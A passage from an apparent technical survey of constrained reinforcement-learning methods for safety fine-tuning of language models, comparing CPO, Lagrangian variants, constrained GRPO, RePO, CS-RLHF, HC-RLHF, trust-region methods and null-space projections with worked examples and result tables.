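This is an equality because both policies visit the same states. The only state is the prompt, and prompts come from a dataset that doesn't depend on the policy. CPO's formula gives the same result. Its error term is proportional to $\gamma$, which can be 0 because a problem with a single decision has no later rewards or costs to discount.

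In the two-token example, the costly response becomes four times as likely, so its weight is 4. Multiplying the old average of 0.01 by this weight gives the correct new average of 0.04.

*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem close to this result for agents that act over several turns. It treats each complete turn as one action. The error term for $T+1$ turns is proportional to $T(T+1)$, so it is zero for a single turn. The paper also shows that switching to token-by-token surrogates adds a penalty that the task itself doesn't require. This penalty is proportional to $L(L-1)$, where $L$ is the largest number of tokens in a turn.

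*EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula that still treats tokens separately. The formula weights each token's advantage by the product of all ratios up to and including that token. This product corrects for the probability of reaching that point in the response, which the usual surrogate leaves out.

### The price in samples

The exact formula replaces the theoretical difficulty with a practical one, because a training run has to estimate the average of $wC$ from a batch, and $w$ is a product of hundreds of ratios. If every token in a 512-token response becomes 1% more likely, that response has a weight of about 163 and can dominate the batch average.

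The usual measure of this problem is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted responses that would give an equally precise estimate. As a rough calculation, suppose the logarithms of the ratios are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. The logarithm of $w$ then has variance $Ts^2$, and the effective share of the batch is

$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}=e^{-Ts^2}.$$

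The table applies this to a batch of 256 responses of 512 tokens each.

| Standard deviation per token | KL divergence of the whole response | Effective share | Effective responses | Largest possible rise in average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0.01 | 98% | 251 | 1.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.64 | 28% | 71 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 2.56 | 0.6% | 1.5 | 20 |

Real weights are probably worse than the bell-curve formula predicts. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the effective share for single tokens in small models. The measured share matched the formula at training step 10, but one step later it fell below 50%, while the formula gives 74%. A few tokens with extreme ratios caused most of the drop.

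Other researchers describe the same obstacle. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) calls the whole-response gradient usually intractable because response probabilities vary so widely. According to *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), practical systems clip or cut off extreme weights, which reduces variance but biases the estimate.

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a variant of GRPO, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product. In the example with a weight of 163, the geometric mean is 1.01. *VESPO* (2026) objects that GSPO gives the same weight to two responses with the same average change per token, even if one is far longer and has a far larger true weight. In practice, EPIC also replaces its products with geometric means, so its training objective no longer matches its exact formula.

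The first row of the table is more encouraging. It applies the cap from CPO's robot experiments, a KL divergence of 0.01, to whole responses. Almost the entire batch remains effective, although the average distance per token, about 0.0025, is 18 times what the quadratic bound would allow. Each step is small, but KL divergence grows with the square of the distance traveled, so about 32 updates in the same direction could take the policy to a divergence of 10 from its starting point.

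The last column is based on a different fact. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) points out that, for scores within a fixed range, limiting the TV distance between whole-response distributions is equivalent to limiting the largest possible gap in average score. A KL divergence of 0.01 allows a TV distance of at most 0.071. One update within that limit can therefore raise the average of a cost between −10 and 10 by at most 1.4, and the share of harmful responses by at most 7 percentage points, however harm is defined.

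So a meaningful guarantee for each update of a language model is possible, and it covers harm that the cost model misses. But it isn't a reason to choose CPO over PPO-Lagrangian, which would have the same guarantee if each update stayed within the same KL cap. Clipping alone doesn't ensure that. The guarantee also limits only the change from one update to the next, so a policy could exceed its cost limit by a little more each time.

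CPO also guarantees that the next policy will meet the cost limit. This requires an estimate of the current average cost, which a batch of 256 responses gives only to within about 1. The predicted change in cost is more precise, with a typical error of about 0.15 under the 0.01 cap if weights and costs are unrelated. But they will be somewhat related, because the optimizer uses the same responses to choose the new policy. With billions of parameters, it can make the harmful responses in the batch less likely without affecting similar ones outside it. Checking a proposed update would therefore require fresh responses.

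### e-COP, an episodic version of CPO

In *e-COP*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2024) adapt constrained updates to tasks that end after a fixed number of steps. They propose the method partly for safety training of language models, but they tested it on simulated robots in Safety Gym. They start from an exact formula for the difference in cost between two policies over an episode of $H$ steps. The formula has no discount factor, so no term in it diverges.

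In principle, they would then solve one constrained problem for each step, working backward from the last. That is too hard in practice, so they make several simplifications. They use the states that the previous policy visited, as CPO does, and PPO's clipping in place of a Fisher matrix. They also add a quadratic damping term to the penalty on cost:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\max\!\Big(0,\;\Psi+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\Big)^2.$$

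Here $\Psi$ is the predicted excess over the limit, $\lambda$ the multiplier and $\beta$ the damping strength. The slope of this term is the weight it puts on cost, which is $\lambda+\beta\Psi$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=2$ and $\beta=0.5$, the weight is 3 when the policy is 2 over the limit, 1 when it is 2 under, and 0 when it is 4 or more under. The term therefore starts to push cost down before the policy reaches the limit, and pushes harder as soon as the policy crosses it.

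This resembles the PID controller's response to the present excess, but $\Psi$ also includes the predicted effect of the update, which FOCOPS and CUP set to zero. After each episode, e-COP adds $\beta$ times the measured excess to $\lambda$, which is the ordinary Lagrangian rule. e-COP, the episodic successor to CPO, is in effect PPO with a multiplier and a damping term.

Agnihotri and colleagues prove that, if $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are large enough, their penalized problem has the same solutions as the constrained one. They present this as giving precise cost control during training. But the theorem concerns exact solutions, and doesn't bound how far the policy can exceed the cost limit after an approximate update from sampled data. Moving to finite episodes removes the division by zero but doesn't restore a guarantee for each update.

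### When an unsafe intermediate policy does damage

The value of a guarantee for each update depends on what happens when a half-trained policy acts. A robot acts in the physical world. *SafeDojo* (2026), which studies robot arms controlled by a vision-and-language model, warns that a single unsafe contact can irreversibly damage hardware.

*SafeDojo* keeps the robot out of most of the training. A video model predicts what each sequence of movements would look like, and a small network estimates the probability of a collision at each step. The policy practices only inside these predictions. All examples of collisions come from simulation, and the adaptation to real robots uses 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. Once mistakes are harmless, *SafeDojo* enforces its cost limit with GRPO and an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. Making unsafe exploration harmless can therefore substitute for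 controlling every update, even where such exploration is a serious danger.

In most safety fine-tuning of language models, no user reads what the model writes during training, so breaking a safety limit partway through does not expose users to unsafe text. A limit that holds at every update would still let developers stop at any point and release the current model, but they can get nearly the same benefit by saving several versions and testing them.

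Limiting each update matters more when a model trains on real users or with live tools. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) describes earlier translation systems that were meant to improve on the fly from user feedback, with each full translation as one action. Users of such a system read the output of every intermediate policy. A bad translation is a mild harm, but an agent that could send emails or delete files during training would do any damage before a cost model scored the action. For such an agent, the case for a per-update limit is about as strong as it is for a robot.

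The mathematics is less favorable for such agents. In the search-agent run that Ren and colleagues analyzed, an episode had about eight turns. If no single turn can change the expected cost by more than 20, their error term is 2,240 times the squared distance between the policies' distributions over complete turns. The error term stays under 0.1 only if the distance for each turn is below 0.007. If a turn has 64 tokens and their changes add up, the limit is again about 0.0001 per token.

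Treating the whole episode as one action would still be exact, because the tools respond with the same probabilities under both policies and those probabilities cancel in $w$. But $w$ is then the product of the ratios for every token the agent wrote in all eight turns, which shrinks the effective sample. Until someone solves that estimation problem, running the tools in a sandbox, where actions have no outside effects, is the more dependable protection.

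Alpaca-7B is also far from the feasible starting point that CPO's guarantee requires, since 53% of its responses are harmful. Under a whole-response KL cap of 0.01, one update can change that share by at most 7 percentage points in either direction. Reaching the final model's 2.45% would therefore take at least eight updates, and CPO might use its recovery step for the first of them. Developers could first train the model to refuse almost everything and then use CPO to make it more helpful within the limit, but that would be a lot of extra training for a model that nobody uses until training ends.

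### Testing the finished model

If only the final policy matters, the guarantee can apply to that policy alone. That is the purpose of the held-out test in HC-RLHF, the method of Chittepu and colleagues. It follows an approach from 2019 called the Seldonian framework, in which an algorithm returns a model only if a statistical test supports its safety. If the cost model's scores for $m$ held-out responses have an average of $\bar C$ and a standard deviation of $\hat\sigma$, the test computes the upper bound

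$$\bar C+\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta},$$

where $t_{1-\delta}$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for $\delta=0.1$.

If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns no solution, and the developers can keep the model they started with.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of returning a model over the limit is at most $\delta$, which they set to 10% in their tests. The proof doesn't depend on how developers train the model, so the same guarantee would hold for models trained with PPO-Lagrangian, CPO or a fixed penalty.

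The margin that HC-RLHF adds to the cost during training raises the model's chance of passing. Its size depends on the training batch and the held-out set. With batches of 256, a held-out set of 4,000 and a spread of 16.7, it would be about 6. In the comparison where HC-RLHF met the two strictest cost limits and Safe RLHF missed them, the margin meant that HC-RLHF was in effect trained toward a lower cost each time. Safe RLHF might also have passed with a similar margin.

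In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues ran the whole procedure 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,000 training prompts and a limit of zero. No run returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 runs would be only 4%, so the result supports the theorem. But every candidate passed its test, so the experiment doesn't show that the test can reject an unsafe one.

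The margin didn't make the models less useful. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model and 100 unseen prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's response more helpful than Safe RLHF's 55 times and less helpful 30 times. It rated HC-RLHF's response more harmless 46 times and less harmless 29 times.

The guarantee covers only the cost model's scores, and it assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the held-out set. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers will rephrase their prompts. The guarantee also covers only a single test, so developers who retrain after each failure and try again have more chances to pass by luck. If five candidates are all exactly at the limit and each gets an independent test, the chance that at least one passes is about 41%.

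Human labels could remove the dependence on the cost model. If people judge 45 randomly chosen responses and find none harmful, developers can be 90% confident that the harmful share is below 5%. A model with Safe RLHF's final harmful rate of 2.45% would need a larger sample. About 7 of 300 responses would be harmful, and developers could then be 90% confident that the true share is below a bound just under 4%. A few hundred labels on the finished model can therefore give a guarantee about harm itself, which neither CPO nor a Lagrange multiplier can provide during training.

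## Language-model training runs with multipliers and penalties

Since Safe RLHF, several groups have trained language models with Lagrange multipliers and compared this approach with fixed weights, faster-reacting multipliers and other penalties. Their runs help show whether a cost limit at every update would prevent the Lagrangian method's failures in practice.

### How GRPO distorts a multiplier

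GRPO standardizes each response's score by subtracting the average score for the same prompt and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores. When there is also a cost, developers can either combine reward and cost into one score and then standardize it, or standardize the two separately and then combine them. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that combining first changes the weights that the multipliers are meant to set.

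Suppose that a model writes four responses to a prompt. Two are helpful, with a reward of 3, and two are less helpful, with a reward of 1. One of each kind is harmful and has a cost of 1, while the others have a cost of 0. The combined score is half the reward minus half the cost. The helpful but harmful response scores 1, which is above the average of 0.75, so GRPO makes it more likely. On a second prompt, the rewards are 2.1 and 1.9 and everything else is the same. The helpful but harmful response now scores 0.55, which is below the average of 0.75, so GRPO makes it less likely.

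| Response | Combined first, rewards 3 and 1 | Combined first, rewards 2.1 and 1.9 | Standardized separately, either prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmful | +0.45 | −0.78 | 0 |
| Less helpful, harmful | −1.34 | −1.18 | −1 |
| Helpful, harmless | +1.34 | +1.18 | +1 |
| Less helpful, harmless | −0.45 | +0.78 | 0 |

When GRPO standardizes the combined score, the weight that it really gives to each standardized component $k$ is

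$$\tilde\lambda_k=\lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_S},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of that component within the group and $\sigma_S$ the spread of the combined score. On the first prompt, reward counts twice as much as cost (0.89 against 0.45). On the second, cost counts five times as much as reward (0.98 against 0.20). Since $\sigma_S$ depends on all the multipliers, raising one of them also changes the weight on the reward and on every other constraint.

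In an extreme case, the size of the multiplier has no effect. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, propose Safety-GRPO, which scores each response as minus the multiplier times its cost. With a single constraint, dividing the scores by their standard deviation cancels the multiplier. If one of four responses is harmful, its standardized score is −1.73 whether the multiplier is 0.1 or 10. The multiplier can therefore only switch the penalty on or off, although Mohri and colleagues describe it as a dynamic penalty weight. They did not run a safety experiment, which might have exposed the problem.

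Girgis and colleagues standardize reward and cost separately, which gives the two equal influence on both prompts in the example. A reward gap of 0.2 then counts as much as a gap of 2. They acknowledge that the update no longer follows the original Lagrangian objective exactly, but the multiplier still rises and falls with the actual violation rate, so the limit still applies to that rate.

### Constrained GRPO on three tasks

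The first test was a 10-by-10 grid in which an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged, with a 1% limit on each kind of violation. With the combined score, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. With separate standardization, the rates rose to their limits and learning was steadier across the five seeds. In a related test with fixed weights, a weight of only 0.01 on lava nearly eliminated contact with it under the combined score.

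In the second test, the distortion made the policy too reckless instead. Girgis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model that reads images and text to plan a car's path, and rewarded it for progress and comfort. Three constraints required the car to avoid causing collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each 99% of the time. A scene's overall score is zero if the car breaks a safety rule. The synthetic scenes start with the car slightly out of position.

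| Method | Overall score, real scenes | Overall score, synthetic scenes | Stayed on drivable area, real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% |
| GRPO, best fixed weights | 0.623 | 0.385 | 76.5% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% |
| Constrained GRPO, combined score | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% |
| Constrained GRPO, standardized separately | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% |

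All four runs with fixed weights left the model worse than it started, including two with weights tuned to the starting model's weaknesses. With the combined score, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum of 1, but the car never met that constraint during training. It kept making more progress for most of the run. With separate standardization, the car got better at staying on the drivable area within about 1,000 steps. Around step 2,500 it began to cause more collisions, and the multiplier for collisions rose sharply in response.

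The third test used grade-school math problems. It rewarded short answers and set constraints on correctness, format and whether the answer was an integer. The table gives the share of correct answers on test problems. GDPO is an earlier method that also standardizes scores separately but has no multipliers.

| Model size | Required in training | PPO-Lagrangian | GDPO | Combined score | Standardized separately |
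|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 60.4% | 62.9% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 64.2% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 89.1% | 76.8% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

Separate standardization beat the combined score at every size, while PPO-Lagrangian did much worse on the two smaller models and slightly better on the largest. Girgis and colleagues report that the runs met the required rates on the training problems and call the drop on new problems small, but at 3 billion parameters their own method fell almost 10 points short on new problems. Any method that enforces a limit on training prompts, including CPO, can miss it on new ones.

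None of these tasks measures harmful text, and the driving and mathematics scores have no error margins. Han's "Safety as a Budget" used the same fix and comes closest to testing for harm.

### Oscillation and the last policy

Convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods often cover only the average of all the policies in a run, but developers release the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the difference with a simple game in which one player chooses $x$ to maximize $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to minimize it. The solution is $x=y=0$. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, each round moves them about 0.5% further from the solution, and after 100 rounds they are 64% further away than at the start. Because they circle the solution, their average position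 stays much closer to it.

In RLHF, the KL penalty provides some damping, but it may not be enough. Li and colleagues test a policy that chooses between two responses. The first has a reward of 1, but picking it more than 30% of the time breaks the safety limit. The second has a reward of 0. The reference model already picks the first response 30% of the time, which is the best policy under the limit. With a KL coefficient of 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, the standard method never converges to that policy.

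That failure depends on the order of updates. In a linear approximation near the solution, deviations grow by about 2% per round if the policy and the multiplier are both updated using the previous round's values, but shrink by about 1.5% per round if the policy is updated first and the multiplier is then updated using the new policy.

Li and colleagues propose an "optimistic" method. In each round it takes a trial step for both the policy and the multiplier, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step using the trial values. Their language-model version applies this idea only to the multiplier, replacing the current excess $e_t$ over the limit with

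$$2e_t-e_{t-1}.$$

When the excess rises from 1 to 2, the multiplier responds as if the excess were 3, and when it falls from 2 to 1, as if it were 0. Summed over a run, these adjusted values equal the ordinary running total plus the current excess, apart from a constant. The method is therefore close to the PID controller without its derivative term, applied to the logarithm of the multiplier.

The theory behind the full method assumes that some policy stays strictly within every limit, that rewards are bounded, and that the reference model gives every response at least a fixed minimum probability. If training could also choose response probabilities freely, the last policy and multiplier would approach the solution at a geometric rate. For a neural network, the proof also assumes that its log-probabilities change smoothly with its parameters and that each update is nearly exact. The last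 policy then gets only near the solution, at a distance that depends on the update error and the minimum probability.

That minimum probability is tiny for text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{2560}$ sequences of 512 tokens, so the least likely one has a probability of at most $10^{-2560}$. The proof also assumes updates that use the Fisher matrix, but Li and colleagues use PPO's clipping instead in their experiment. The proof therefore gives little assurance about real training runs.

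Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 prompts, using the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF. The optimistic method met the safety limit with a competitive reward, while the standard method ended less safe. The optimistic method also had better reward and safety scores on test prompts. But they had chosen large step sizes to make the standard method unstable. Their multiplier step was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF. They plot the results without giving final figures, and the scores come from the same models that guided training. The experiment shows that oscillation can harm a language model's final policy, but it doesn't show that this happens at ordinary settings.

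A smaller run had no such trouble. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 70-million-parameter model on Safe RLHF data, taking several multiplier steps for each policy step, and the combined objective converged. They tracked only that objective, so the run provides no evidence about harm. Their proof for this algorithm also doesn't cover an ordinary Lagrangian, which is linear in the multiplier, because it requires the objective to curve with respect to the multiplier.

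### RePO: penalizing each harmful response

Even after the multiplier converges, a model may still give harmful responses often, because very safe responses lower the average harmfulness. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

RePO replaces each cost $C$ with $\max(C,0)$. Two responses with costs of −10 and 5 have an average cost of −2.5 but an average penalty of 2.5. In each batch, RePO trains only for helpfulness on responses that the cost model scores as safe. On the others, it trains on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, all divided by $1+\lambda$, as in Safe RLHF. Training therefore doesn't reward making a safe response even safer, which removes one incentive to refuse harmless requests.

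The weight $\lambda$ is no longer a Lagrange multiplier, because it rises whenever the average penalty is above zero and never falls. A language model gives every response some probability, so the average penalty never reaches zero. In a long enough run, $\lambda$ therefore rises to the developers' cap and becomes a fixed weight.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, the stepwise method of Wachi and colleagues. They used Safe RLHF's released reward and cost models both for training and as judges. GPT-4 also judged safety, mostly on prompts from other datasets.

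| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
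| Llama 3.2, 3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF brought the smaller model's average cost to −6.92, well under zero, yet its own cost model still scored 23% of the responses as unsafe. RePO more than halved that share and kept more of the reward. In another test, Peng and colleagues started from a model that already met the average limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the average limit did not make it safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses. This is the clearest evidence that averaging itself causes harm, though no humans judged these responses.

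Peng and colleagues are also among the few in this literature who give a reason for not using a projection method. They write that it could be infeasible because it would have to search a vast space of possible responses. The objection is fair when the limit applies to every response. But PCPO, the method they cite, moves the policy's parameters to meet a linear estimate of the average cost and doesn't search responses. The objection therefore doesn't explain why Safe RLHF, which limits the average, doesn't use projection.

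### CS-RLHF: a fixed penalty and new cost labels

Pandit and colleagues drop the adaptive multiplier as well, but keep the average. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximizes

$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

with a fixed $\lambda$. Unlike an ordinary fixed weight, this penalty disappears once the average cost is within the limit, so a large weight doesn't push the policy further than necessary. It solves the earlier problem of minimizing $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit, for which no ordinary weight worked. With a limit of 0.5, any weight above about 1.73 gives exactly the right answer.

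The accompanying theorem bounds the excess, because at the optimum the penalty can't be larger than the reward that the policy gains by breaking the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the excess is at most $R/\lambda$, so guaranteeing that it stays within 0.1 when $R=20$ takes a weight of $\lambda=200$. Pandit and colleagues instead chose a moderate weight by trial. The bound also assumes the exact optimum, which real training doesn't reach. Near the limit, noise in a batch's average cost would switch the whole penalty on and off.

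They also change the cost model. They argue that training on comparisons can push a safe response's score above zero because it is less safe than another safe response. They expect the comparisons to outweigh the safety labels, since five responses yield ten comparisons but only five labels. They overlook that the loss Dai and colleagues published repeats both responses' safety labels in every comparison. Once a safe response's score reaches zero, those labels push it down at least as hard as comparisons with lower-scoring responses push it up.

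Pandit and colleagues also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words. For example, when a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, it scored a response that suggested a locksmith as unsafe. They trained a replacement on 2,500 responses labeled as safe or unsafe. On XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, the old cost model scored 0.07 on Safe RLHF's responses and the new one scored 0.91, close to the human reviewers' 0.89.

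The gap may be exaggerated. When Peng and colleagues applied Safe RLHF's released cost model to Safe RLHF's responses, it rated 90.6% of them safe, compared with 9.4% in Pandit and colleagues' test. Different prompts are unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the two groups may have used different versions or thresholds.

People also compared the finished models' responses to 1,172 prompts:

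| CS-RLHF against | More harmless (wins, losses, ties) | More helpful (wins, losses, ties) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 677, 455, 40 | 602, 503, 67 |
| SACPO | 554, 509, 109 | 695, 461, 16 |
| SACPO with averaged parameters | 127, 97, 948 | 432, 258, 482 |

CS-RLHF was clearly safer than Safe RLHF, but its lead over SACPO in harmlessness was small enough to be due to chance. These comparisons changed the cost model and the penalty together, so they don't show which one helped. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, 106 of CS-RLHF's responses were rated safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. CS-RLHF's own cost model, which had guided its training, scored these responses.

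### Which failures a limit at every update would prevent

Most of these failures happened because the multiplier, or the number controlling it, didn't correspond to what the developers wanted to control. GRPO gave the multiplier a different weight than intended, many responses were harmful even though the average cost was below zero, and a flawed cost model scored harmless responses as harmful.

CPO would not have prevented any of these problems. It limits the same average cost, so it too would allow a model whose responses are unsafe nearly half the time, and it relies on the same cost model. It would also need cost gradients in their original units to predict the next policy's cost, and GRPO's division by the spread within each group would distort that prediction.

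A cost limit at every update addresses lag and overshoot, but the evidence that lag harms language models is the weakest of all. It comes mainly from the run with deliberately large steps, along with the probable overshoot in Han's study and the collapses that the Safe RLHF group prevented by capping the multiplier. Taking smaller steps, capping the multiplier or adding a term for the current excess over the limit would each be much simpler than using CPO.

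Developers could apply CPO to a better measure, such as the average of $\max(C,0)$ or the share of harmful responses. But they could also constrain the same measure with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, and most of the safety gain would probably come from the measure rather than from CPO.

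## Language-model training runs with trust regions and projections

CPO combines a trust region with a cost limit. Several groups have trained language models with explicit trust regions but no cost limit, and others have used projections to protect a model's abilities during safety training. These runs show how much of CPO's approach already works on language models.

### Trust regions without a cost limit

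Qi and colleagues keep most of PPO but replace the probability ratio in its clipping test. Their method, DPPO, can use the difference between the token's old and new probabilities instead:

$$D=\big|\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\text{token})-\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(\text{token})\,\big|.$$

This is the TV distance between the two policies with all the other tokens merged into one. DPPO drops a token's gradient when $D$ is above a threshold and the update would move the token's probability further in the same direction. The two tests give different results for both the rare token and the dominant token from the earlier example, as this table shows for an illustrative threshold of 0.1 and a clip range of 0.2.

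| Change in probability | Ratio | PPO | Difference | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | Blocks further change | 0.0099 | Allows it |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | Allows it | 0.19 | Blocks further change |

The new test takes almost no extra computation, because training already needs both probabilities. But it can miss changes in the probabilities of tokens that weren't sampled. If the sampled token stays at 0.5 while two others swap probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, $D$ is zero but the true distance is 0.3. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same. With both versions, as with clipping, gradients from other tokens can still push the policy past the threshold.

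Qi and colleagues tested whether a trust region matters at the very small learning rates typically used for language models. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 math problems that it could solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO, which uses a trust region, nearly did, while two methods without one collapsed. Blocking only the updates that cut the probability of a token in a poor response by 0.5 or more was enough to prevent the collapse. These made up at most 0.5% of updates. Safety training also penalizes responses to which the model assigns a high probability, so it may be prone to the same failure.

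In five larger setups, with models of up to 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned math faster and more stably than GRPO. It also reached a higher reward than GRPO in two further runs that used a learned reward model, as RLHF does. One of these two runs trained on human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, but neither had a separate cost.

Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, enforce the trust region more directly. If an update moves a token's distribution more than a KL divergence of $\epsilon$ from the old policy, TROLL replaces it with the nearest distribution inside the limit. The result is a blend of the old policy and the proposed one $\tilde\pi$:

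$$\pi\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta\log\pi_{\mathrm{old}}+\log\tilde\pi}{\eta+1}\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ is a Lagrange multiplier that TROLL solves for separately at each token. Suppose the old policy gives two tokens 50% each and the update would give them 90% and 10%, a KL divergence of 0.37. If the limit is 0.13, $\eta$ is 1 and the projection gives them 75% and 25%.

TROLL applies the projection to the probabilities in the training loss. The network's own outputs can still exceed the limit, so TROLL adds a penalty for differing from the projected distribution. To save memory, it keeps only the most likely tokens at each position. Out of a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, five to ten usually account for 99.999% of the probability.

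Becker and colleagues trained models of up to 14 billion parameters. Models trained with TROLL generally scored 3 to 10 percentage points higher on math problems than models trained with clipping, and 7 to 18 points higher on coding problems. On held-out math problems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with PPO went from 60.2% to 71.5%. The extra computation was small and doesn't grow with the size of the model.

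CAPO, the method of Melo and colleagues, predicts what an update will do before making it, using a model of only the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into token scores. For a proposed step $\Delta$ in that layer, it estimates the change in the reward objective and the KL divergence:

$$g^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^\top\tilde H_J\Delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac12\Delta^\top\tilde F\Delta.$$

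$\tilde H_J$ is the curvature of the objective and $\tilde F$ is the Fisher matrix, both for the last layer. CAPO never builds either matrix because it needs only their effect along one direction. It then drops the tokens that contribute most to an abrupt change, usually fewer than 8% of all tokens.

CAPO needed up to 30 times fewer completions than standard GRPO when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems. Most of that gain comes from a higher learning rate and smaller batches, settings under which GRPO collapsed. CAPO adds little computing time. In principle, the same last-layer model could predict the change in a cost, and CAPO could then drop tokens that would push the policy over the cost limit. Melo and colleagues don't try this, and nobody knows whether the prediction would be accurate enough.

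Lee, Lyou and colleagues (2026), in *QUATRO*, set a separate KL limit $\delta$ for each prompt. To find the prompt's multiplier $\lambda$, they minimize

$$\lambda\Big(\delta+\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[e^{R(y)/\lambda}\big]\Big),$$

where $R$ is the reward. The best policy then weights each old response by $\exp(R/\lambda)$. If half of the responses earn a reward of 1, the rest earn 0, and $\delta=0.11$, the multiplier is 1 and the good half should grow to 73%. The calculation involves one unknown per prompt and takes negligible time. On Qwen2.5-Math models, QUATRO beat GRPO-style methods, especially when the model had several attempts at each problem.

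QUATRO's target is the FOCOPS target without the cost. From a group of responses to the same prompt, it estimates the sum over all actions that Zhang and colleagues judged impractical to compute. With a cost $C$ and a limit $d$ on its average, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\nu\ge0,\;\lambda_x>0}\;\;\nu d+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lambda_x\Big(\delta+\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[e^{(R-\nu C)/\lambda_x}\big]\Big)\Big],$$

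where $\lambda_x$ is the multiplier for prompt $x$. Solving it would give a new cost multiplier $\nu$ at every update without a Fisher matrix, which FOCOPS and CUP can't do in practice. Lee and colleagues don't take this step. The multiplier would also be noisy, since each batch contains only a few responses per prompt.

Most tests of these methods used math and code, where a program can check the answer. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) is a partial exception because it includes alignment tasks on models of up to 8 billion parameters. It replaces clipping with a quadratic penalty derived from a limit on TV distance.

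Trust regions are practical for language models as long as they work with output probabilities or a single layer. They limit the size of an update but do not measure its effect on harm, so they all allow a small update that makes harmful text more likely. Developers could still use any of these trust regions in place of clipping in PPO-Lagrangian.

### Projections that protect capability

Safety training often weakens a model's other abilities, an effect known as the alignment tax. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this by removing the part of each safety update that would affect general tasks. Their method, NSPO, handles each weight matrix $W$ separately. Before training, they run the model on general prompts and collect the inputs that reach $W$ as the columns of a matrix $K$. An update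 $\Delta$ with $\Delta K=0$ leaves the outputs of $W$ for those inputs unchanged, because $(W+\Delta)K=WK$.

Next they look for input directions that general prompts hardly use, which are the eigenvectors of $KK^\top$ with eigenvalues below 0.0005. With these as the columns of $\hat U$, the safety gradient $G$ becomes

$$G\,\hat U\hat U^\top.$$

Suppose $W$ has two inputs and one output, and general prompts use only the first input. Projection changes a safety gradient of (3, 4) to (0, 4). The update then leaves the output on general prompts unchanged but can still change the response to a harmful prompt that uses the second input.

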